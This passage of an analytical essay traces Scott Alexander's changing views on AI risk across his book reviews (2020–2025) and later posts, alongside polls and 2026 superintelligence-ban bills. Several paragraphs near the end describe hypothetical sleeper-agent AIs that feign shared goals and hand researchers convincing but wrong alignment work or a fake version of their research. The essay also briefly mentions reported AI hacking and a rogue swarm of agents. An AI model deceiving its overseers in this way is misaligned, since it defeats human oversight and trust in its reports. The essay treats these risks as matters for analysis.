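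The two campaigns had very different tones. MacAskill was quick to say that he didn't want anyone to sacrifice present needs for the future, which sidestepped critics who thought it insensitive to worry about future people when so many were suffering now. Part of Alexander wanted him to argue back. He imagined someone telling abolitionists that it's insensitive to worry about black people when so many white people are suffering. That objection only makes sense to somebody who already thinks white people matter more, which is what abolitionists were disputing. But Alexander called his wish for a rebuttal a selfish preference for watching philosophers have interesting fights, and he mostly agreed with MacAskill's "boring good-PR point" that caring about the future rarely conflicts with caring about the present.

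Yudkowsky and Soares didn't sidestep anything, and Alexander complained that they should have hurried past their most alarming section. He thought a true statement of their plan was too easy to misquote, whereas with Russell he had worried that false alarms would damage AI researchers' credibility.

Alexander notes that moderates and MIRI both say what they believe, and that each side, "coincidentally", thinks its own message is better publicity. Moderates want to stay on good terms with academia, industry and government. MIRI thinks the public is sick of careful, focus-grouped language and might rise up if somebody stated the case plainly.

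There is a little evidence on MIRI's side. *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that, before publication, its writer had assumed many people privately took the danger seriously but far fewer would publicly endorse a book with such a blunt title. So many scientists and academics did that he thought he might have been largely wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares's website includes praise for the book from the physicist Max Tegmark, who calls it the most important book of the decade, and from the security expert Bruce Schneier. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote that the issue demands attention, which falls well short of asking for a treaty.

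### The Harry Potter story

Alexander had a particular reason not to dismiss the book's chances as a campaign. About fifteen years earlier, Yudkowsky had tried to help AI safety by writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction in which Harry tests his professors' spells with the scientific method. Alexander doubted at the time that this was a good use of Yudkowsky's time, and now says he was "wronger than anyone has ever been wrong before". Hundreds of thousands of people read it. He still meets bright MIT students who say in public that they work on AI safety because of something to do with their adviser, but admit in private that the fan fiction was the reason. He values their work at a few billion dollars, at the prices Sam Altman or Mark Zuckerberg would pay.

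The billions are more or less a joke, but the rest has some support, mostly from anecdotes. The index page *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* quotes an earlier post in which Alexander made a similar claim, that a "surprising number" of people came into the rationalist and effective altruist world through the story. He was explaining why he hadn't funded a plan to give copies to students in Bangalore. The last time somebody tried this, many people got angry that charity money was paying for fan fiction. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Silicon Valleys Obsession With the AI Apocalypse* describes Sonia Joseph, who first read the story at 14, read it four times in her teens, and looked for Yudkowsky's other writing.

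Surveys of people in and around effective altruism in 2020 found some who had first met these ideas through the story, but more had heard of them from somebody they knew. Alexander's MIT students aren't a random sample either, since people who loved Yudkowsky's fan fiction are especially likely to want to talk to Alexander. Some of them would probably have found the field anyway. It seems safe to say that the story brought in a good number of talented people, but the claim that it brought in "a substantial percent" of the best science undergraduates in the world is much less certain.

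Even if he's right, that doesn't tell us much about whether the new book can help win a treaty. A few hundred clever teenagers can transform a field with a handful of full-time workers, but a treaty needs governments. In a democracy, that means persuading many ordinary voters, who won't read a 600,000-word Harry Potter story.

### Does everyone hate AI?

Alexander thinks voters might be ready to support a ban. He writes that more than two-thirds of Americans with an opinion on AI are against it, and that most say they expect it to harm them personally. If everyone hates it and we're a democracy, he asks, "couldn't we just stop?"

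Alexander doesn't name the poll, but his figures fit the Pew Research Center survey in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). KIRO 7 reported that 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over twenty years, and twice as many expected a negative one. The pessimists were therefore about two-thirds of those who took a side. On personal effects, 43 per cent expected harm and about a quarter expected benefit, according to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025). So "most" is right only if you leave out the third or so of Americans who chose neither.

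Polls from autumn 2026, taken after the summer's hacking incidents, found no more hostility to AI than earlier ones. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57 per cent of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42 per cent thought it was good, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports. Americans split 50 to 49 in favour on whether it was good for them personally. These questions are about the present, while Pew asked about the next twenty years, so the numbers don't show that Americans have warmed to AI. They do suggest Alexander was exaggerating when he wrote that everyone hates it.

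Americans also want AI kept under control rather than halted. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and about 80 per cent thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that, in a survey from the same month, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it, and faster than China, and they hoped for medical breakthroughs. A treaty that included China might ease the concern about competition, but it wouldn't address the hope for medical breakthroughs.

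The public also isn't mainly worried about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 per cent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33 per cent a high risk of it wiping out humanity. That third is a minority, but a remarkably large one for an idea that only a few bloggers used to hold.

### The year after publication

*IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reports that the book reached seventh place on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book nonfiction, and eighth for hardcovers. These rankings compare sales in a particular week, so they don't show how many people read the book. According to the publisher's description, the New Yorker and the Guardian chose it among the best books of 2025.

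A month after the book came out, an open letter called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Bannon signed it, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. By September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes efforts in both Britain and America. On 8 September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking an international ban, according to the campaigner Andrea Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

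In America, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later that month. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to twenty years. The bill would also commit the United States to pursuing international agreements.

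This is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares want than most people would have predicted in 2025, but it's hard to say how much the book contributed. The sponsors cite discoveries from the previous few months that AI systems had hacked into computers, could create new viruses and could automate research. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic added to the pressure. He warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and a colleague who stayed, Evan Hubinger, put the chance at over 10 per cent within ten years, according to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*. The book may have made politicians more willing to believe them. It may have been the seed that Alexander imagined dropping into a solution of fear and hostility, but a rogue swarm of agents was also adding to the fear at the time.

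The bill also shows why the treaty's drafters preferred to count chips. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, on the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The draft treaty mostly avoids this argument because inspectors would only have to measure a training run, not judge how capable the resulting AI was. But it would also stop harmless large runs unless the agency made an exception.

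None of the American bills looked likely to pass soon. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, noted in October that Congress was in recess before the midterm elections. President Trump had already told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He seems not to have known that the word had a specific meaning. He thought "artificial" made intelligence sound fake, and ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The government broadcaster VOA now calls ordinary AI "SI", which probably makes it harder to explain to voters what a ban on superintelligence would cover.

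The companies have slowed down a little, for their own reasons. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" the development of AI, and OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. Miotti thinks pacing would do nothing about the danger of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably agree, since a slower race still ends with somebody building superhuman AI. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, blamed the race on commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise build it first. The book's final chapter tries to get governments out of the same trap.

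In September the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when Trump met Xi Jinping in China in November, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement, and Trump still opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares had asked leaders to say that they would stop if everyone else did, and neither Trump nor Xi has said that.

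## How Alexander's own views changed from 2020 to 2026

Alexander didn't endorse the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, but by June 2026 he was supporting campaigns to pause AI. In January 2020 he had reprinted, with approval, a passage in which both sides of the debate agree that nobody should try to ban AI research. The three reviews compare as follows:

| | *Human Compatible* (January 2020) | *What We Owe the Future* (August 2022) | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) |
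|---|---|---|---|
| What the book asks | Could superintelligent machines be dangerous, and how could people build safe ones? | Should people care about the far future, and what should they do about it? | Would superintelligence built with today's methods kill everyone, and should governments stop it? |
| What Alexander endorsed | The case for worry, and Russell's plan for machines that learn what people want | An obligation to future people, and MacAskill's view that it rarely conflicts with helping people now | The basic case for danger, and the ban as a fitting response "given their assumptions" |
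| What he rejected | Alarm over deepfakes, biased algorithms, radicalisation and job losses | The Repugnant Conclusion, and the idea that people need longtermism to care about AI | Near-certain doom, a sudden takeoff and the Sable story |
| Probability and time frame | None | None of his own; he quoted Cotra's 10 per cent by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052 for transformative AI | A p(doom) below 25 per cent, and at least 5 to 10 per cent for the "full nightmare scenario" within ten years |
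| Remedy he favoured | Research on control, such as Russell's | Work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war, because they could kill people alive today | Honest AI companies, help for the responsible ones, research into AI goals, and bigger decisions later |

Only the last review gives a probability of Alexander's own, so the reviews alone can't show whether he became more or less worried. His other posts help because he gave probabilities in them from 2023 onwards.

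### The record outside the reviews

In early 2022 Alexander wrote a series of posts about Yudkowsky's arguments with other researchers. *Practically-a-book review* (Alexander, 2022) covered Yudkowsky's debate with Richard Ngo about whether AIs that work as tools would be safer than ones that act as agents. Alexander began with a short history, read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) on 19 January, in which AI safety had started as the hobbyhorse of "a few weird transhumanists" and become a respectable field, with safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, plenty of money, and slow but encouraging progress. He wrote that Yudkowsky, one of the original transhumanists, was "having none of this".

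The series then covered Yudkowsky's dispute with Cotra over *Biological Anchors*, whose dates Alexander quoted in his review that August. In April it covered the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expected a gradual takeoff. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that Christiano predicted the world economy would double within a four-year period before it ever doubled within one year. Christiano still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

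Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the step from chimpanzees to humans. That step roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, as the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees had done, but it also produced mathematics and nuclear bombs. Christiano replied that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused ability. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department and then opens one. AI companies do select for useful abilities, so they're unlikely to miss such an easy gain for long.

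In 2022, Christiano convinced Alexander not to put much weight on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. This helps explain the 2025 review, in which Alexander said he didn't understand why Yudkowsky and Soares expected an AI to become dangerous suddenly. He referred readers to Soares's essay, which relies mainly on human evolution, a kind of evidence Alexander had already discounted.

He also explained in the April post why the speed of takeoff matters for policy. If takeoff is sudden, researchers have to solve alignment in advance, without trial and error. If it's gradual, people will see it coming, so they should spend less effort on getting every technical detail right beforehand and more on being able to steer governments and companies. This partly explains why he praised a Berkeley laboratory's mathematics in 2020 but by 2025 was mostly discussing how companies should behave.

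On 13 March 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander put the risk from AI at "probably around 33%", though he said he went back and forth more than he could justify. He also listed other people's estimates: 3% for MacAskill, 10–20% for Christiano, about 30% for the average person working on alignment, 35% for Lifland, and over 90% for Yudkowsky. In a later Astral Codex Ten post replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he specified that the 33% was the chance of AI causing human extinction.

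Alexander expected AIs as clever as human geniuses in the 2030s and "world-killers" in the 2040s, meaning AIs able to invent weapons that kill everyone. In between, millions of copies of the genius-level AIs could work on alignment for centuries of subjective time. People would give them all the computing power and data they needed, while a world-killer would have to work in secret. The danger was that some of the genius-level AIs would be sleeper agents, which pretend to share people's aims and hand over a convincing but wrong solution. He thought genius-level AIs would probably arrive in time to help.

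When the AI 2027 team published its scenario in 2025, Alexander expected slower progress than its typical member did. He recalls telling an interviewer or reader at the time that there was "only like 20% chance" of things going as fast as the scenario, and that his own median was the later 2020s or early 2030s.

Alexander wrote the fullest statement of his views on AI, *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 11 June 2026), after somebody misinterpreted his beliefs. Its central idea is a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. In the scenario he considers most likely, AI can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs in 2031, and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

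| Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 (Cotra's figures) | AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did |
| 2023 | About 33% | AI causes human extinction |
| 2023 | 2030s, then 2040s | AIs as clever as human geniuses, then AIs that could kill everyone |
| 2025, AI 2027 | About 20% | Events go as fast as in the scenario |
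| September 2025 | Below 25% | His p(doom), with no exact outcome stated |
| September 2025 | At least 5 to 10% | The "full nightmare scenario" within ten years, as a minimum that is hard to argue below |
| June 2026 | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, if no pause or catastrophe intervenes |
| June 2026 | 20% | The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity |
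| June 2026 | 30% of the remaining cases | Humanity permanently loses its potential in some other way, such as a dictatorship, a nuclear war or an engineered plague |

Together, the last two rows give about a 44 per cent chance of some kind of existential catastrophe (20 per cent, plus 30 per cent of the remaining 80). Alexander uses "p(doom)" only for the 20 per cent, so comparing that figure with someone else's broader estimate would make him seem far less worried than he is.

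His new figures also imply a risk near the bottom of the range that he said in 2025 was hard to get below. He gives a 50 per cent chance of the job-replacing AI by 2034, a 50 per cent chance that the point of no return follows within ten years, and a 20 per cent chance of hostile AI, which multiply to 5 per cent. That's on the high side for a disaster by 2035, because it includes cases where the AI arrives in 2034 and the point of no return comes in 2043. The figure would be higher if early arrival tends to go with a short wait before the point of no return.

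### From "crazy people" to "boring moderate"

At the end of his 2020 Slate Star Codex review, Alexander compared how he and Russell had come to worry about AI. He had spent his time with transhumanists and neophiles (people drawn to whatever is new), who think of the most extreme scenario and back down if it seems wrong. Russell had spent his with sober researchers, who start from the most conservative view and give way when the evidence is overwhelming. Alexander hoped they would meet in the middle, and thought they almost had. He wrote that Russell's book might be what an honest look at the subject produces "if you have fewer crazy people in your intellectual pedigree than I do".

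In his 2025 review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls himself "a boring moderate". His views had changed less than this suggests, because he was comparing himself with different people. He had learned about AI from Yudkowsky's circle, which made him look odd beside a Berkeley professor, but he never shared Yudkowsky's certainty, so he looked mild beside MIRI. Most people would be alarmed by someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 or 30 per cent, though MIRI would find that person complacent.

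Alexander's position within the field shifted a little. In 2023 his estimate of 33 per cent was slightly above the figure he gave for the average person working on alignment. By 2026 he called himself more optimistic about alignment than the average person who thinks about AI safety, though more pessimistic than the general public. He suspected his relative optimism came from not understanding the technical methods well enough to see their flaws.

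Russell's views also changed, and he now wants a barrier against unproven AI systems. That is a more radical policy than Alexander was pursuing in 2025, when he described his own efforts as urging OpenAI "to be 25% more transparent or whatever".

### From no ban to a pause

Alexander's 2020 remark about not banning AI research did not include the word "yet". By 2023 he saw some use for people who block new technology. He had listed a slowdown among the ways humanity might survive, if early AI failures frightened everybody enough. He also ended his reply to Cowen by joking that America has designed its society "for excellence at strangling innovation" and now faced a problem that only obstructionists, overactive regulators, anti-tech zealots and socialists could solve.

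In 2025, while considering what Yudkowsky and Soares's book might achieve, Alexander asked whether a democracy that hated AI could "just stop". He called their plan a stretch, and said this was partly why he stuck to moderate proposals.

Nine months later he estimated the chances of a pause. If the United States wanted one and approached China at once, he thought there was a 15 per cent chance of a well-designed agreement that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. He thought there was a 40 per cent chance of such an agreement at some time before the point of no return. The second figure is higher, even though it includes the possibility that America never tries, because it leaves time for a frightening accident or a friendlier American government.

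He has in mind a milder pause than the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two countries would monitor each other's data centres and limit training to a slow, agreed rate, so that researchers could test each generation of AI thoroughly before release. He is less hopeful about a complete stop, because better methods would eventually let small groups elsewhere race ahead. He thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years.

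He also tried to estimate the risks of a pause. He guesses that over thirty years without more advanced AI, humanity would have a 5 per cent chance of destroying itself with bioweapons, 5 per cent with nuclear weapons, and 5 per cent through some kind of social decline, or about 14 per cent in total. Elsewhere in the post he estimates that p(doom) is 20 points lower with an excellent alignment team that has years to work than with a mediocre, rushed one. On these two figures alone, a thirty-year pause is worth having if it gives the world the excellent team, but not if it lowers p(doom) by only half as much. If the risks are spread evenly over the thirty years, a five-year pause carries a risk of only about two and a half points, which fits his description of short pauses as "no-brainers".

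Alexander worries that the strongest pause activism creates needless enemies, could force through a badly designed pause, and wastes effort attacking alignment researchers and the more careful companies. He thinks some current pause campaigners might do more harm than good if they gained power. He still thinks extra activism by other people now helps on balance, and says he is "nervously but committedly supporting it".

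### Why his position changed

A change in his estimates is one possible explanation, but they fell only modestly, from 33 to 20 per cent. Alexander gives some reasons on Astral Codex Ten that could explain the fall. Language models seem surprisingly friendly, and they already appear to know what humans value, which people once thought nearly impossible to teach a machine. Companies can also train a model to act on that knowledge, using another model's judgements of its behaviour. Studies of "emergent misalignment" give him a further reason for hope. They show that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it worse in many others, so good behaviour might spread in the same way.

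But Alexander doesn't claim that his 20 per cent estimate is very precise, and he admits that he may be attached to it because it "doesn't sound too high or too low". He doesn't cut it to 12 per cent to account for a 40 per cent chance of a pause, arguing that a pause is likelier in worlds that were safer anyway and would mostly postpone the danger. He also relies heavily on other people's forecasts for his dates. He used Cotra's in 2022, and in 2026 he mostly defers to the AI 2027 team's updated ones. He prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly for what he calls cowardly reasons.

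Lower estimates also can't explain why he came to support a pause, since they should have made him less interested in one. Earlier dates don't explain it either. In the 2026 post, he puts the point of no return at roughly the time when, in 2023, he expected world-killers. His dates are much earlier than the ones he quoted from Cotra in 2022, but most of that change had happened by March 2023, and he still called himself a moderate two and a half years later.

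Another explanation is that the books were about different questions. Russell wanted readers to accept that smarter-than-human machines might be dangerous, and Alexander already did. MacAskill wrote about the distant future, and Alexander answered that the danger was close enough to kill his readers. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that building such machines would almost certainly kill everyone, and he wasn't that sure. Someone whose views never changed could have written all three reviews. Alexander had praised Russell for not relying on a sudden takeoff, and he criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for depending on one. The different questions explain most of the difference in tone between the reviews, but not his support for a pause in 2026, which he set out in a post that wasn't about any book.

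Changes in the debate best explain why Alexander came to support a pause. In 2020 he could plausibly say that neither side wanted a ban. Then Yudkowsky and Soares asked for one, and by 2026 politicians in Britain and America were drafting bills. This fits Alexander's own reasoning. He justifies backing the activists by saying that AI has become politically prominent enough for more activism to help, and he refers to a time "before I even thought pausing was a realistic option". Once he thought a pause could happen, he didn't need to become more afraid of AI to support one. But he also changed his mind about more than whether a ban was achievable. In 2015 he had heartily agreed that anybody who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot.

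Alexander's attitude to false alarms also changed. In 2020 he feared that people who warned about deepfakes would lose their credibility before the warning that mattered. In a post that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) read out in December, he defends people whose warnings turn out to be early. Anyone who is properly cautious about a danger that will arrive at an unknown time will be wrong each time they warn of it, until it comes. By then people have learned to laugh at the warnings, so they are unprepared. The two positions are compatible, because he thought the deepfake alarm was already false when people raised it, whereas a doctor who warns against an untested drug is being reasonable even if the patient turns out fine. But by 2024 he was more concerned about listeners drawing the wrong lesson than about the reputation of the people giving the warning.

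Throughout, Alexander has rejected the idea that uncertainty about AI is a reason to think it is safe. In 2020 he praised Russell for applying common sense to AI. In 2023 he asked Cowen to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, and argued that nobody would conclude it was harmless just because they couldn't say what it would do. He used COVID to make the same point in 2023 and 2025.

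Alexander praised Russell's assistance games in 2020 but had set out serious doubts about them by October 2022. In 2026, as in 2023, his main hope is large numbers of AIs about as capable as the best human researchers, which he expects to solve alignment before any AI can take over. Since 2023 he has added an answer to the worry about sleeper agents. A hostile AI would want its successor to share its own goals, so it would have to do good alignment research in secret while showing people a fake version, and he thinks people could plausibly catch it doing both. He concedes that most of the smartest alignment researchers are much more pessimistic than he is.
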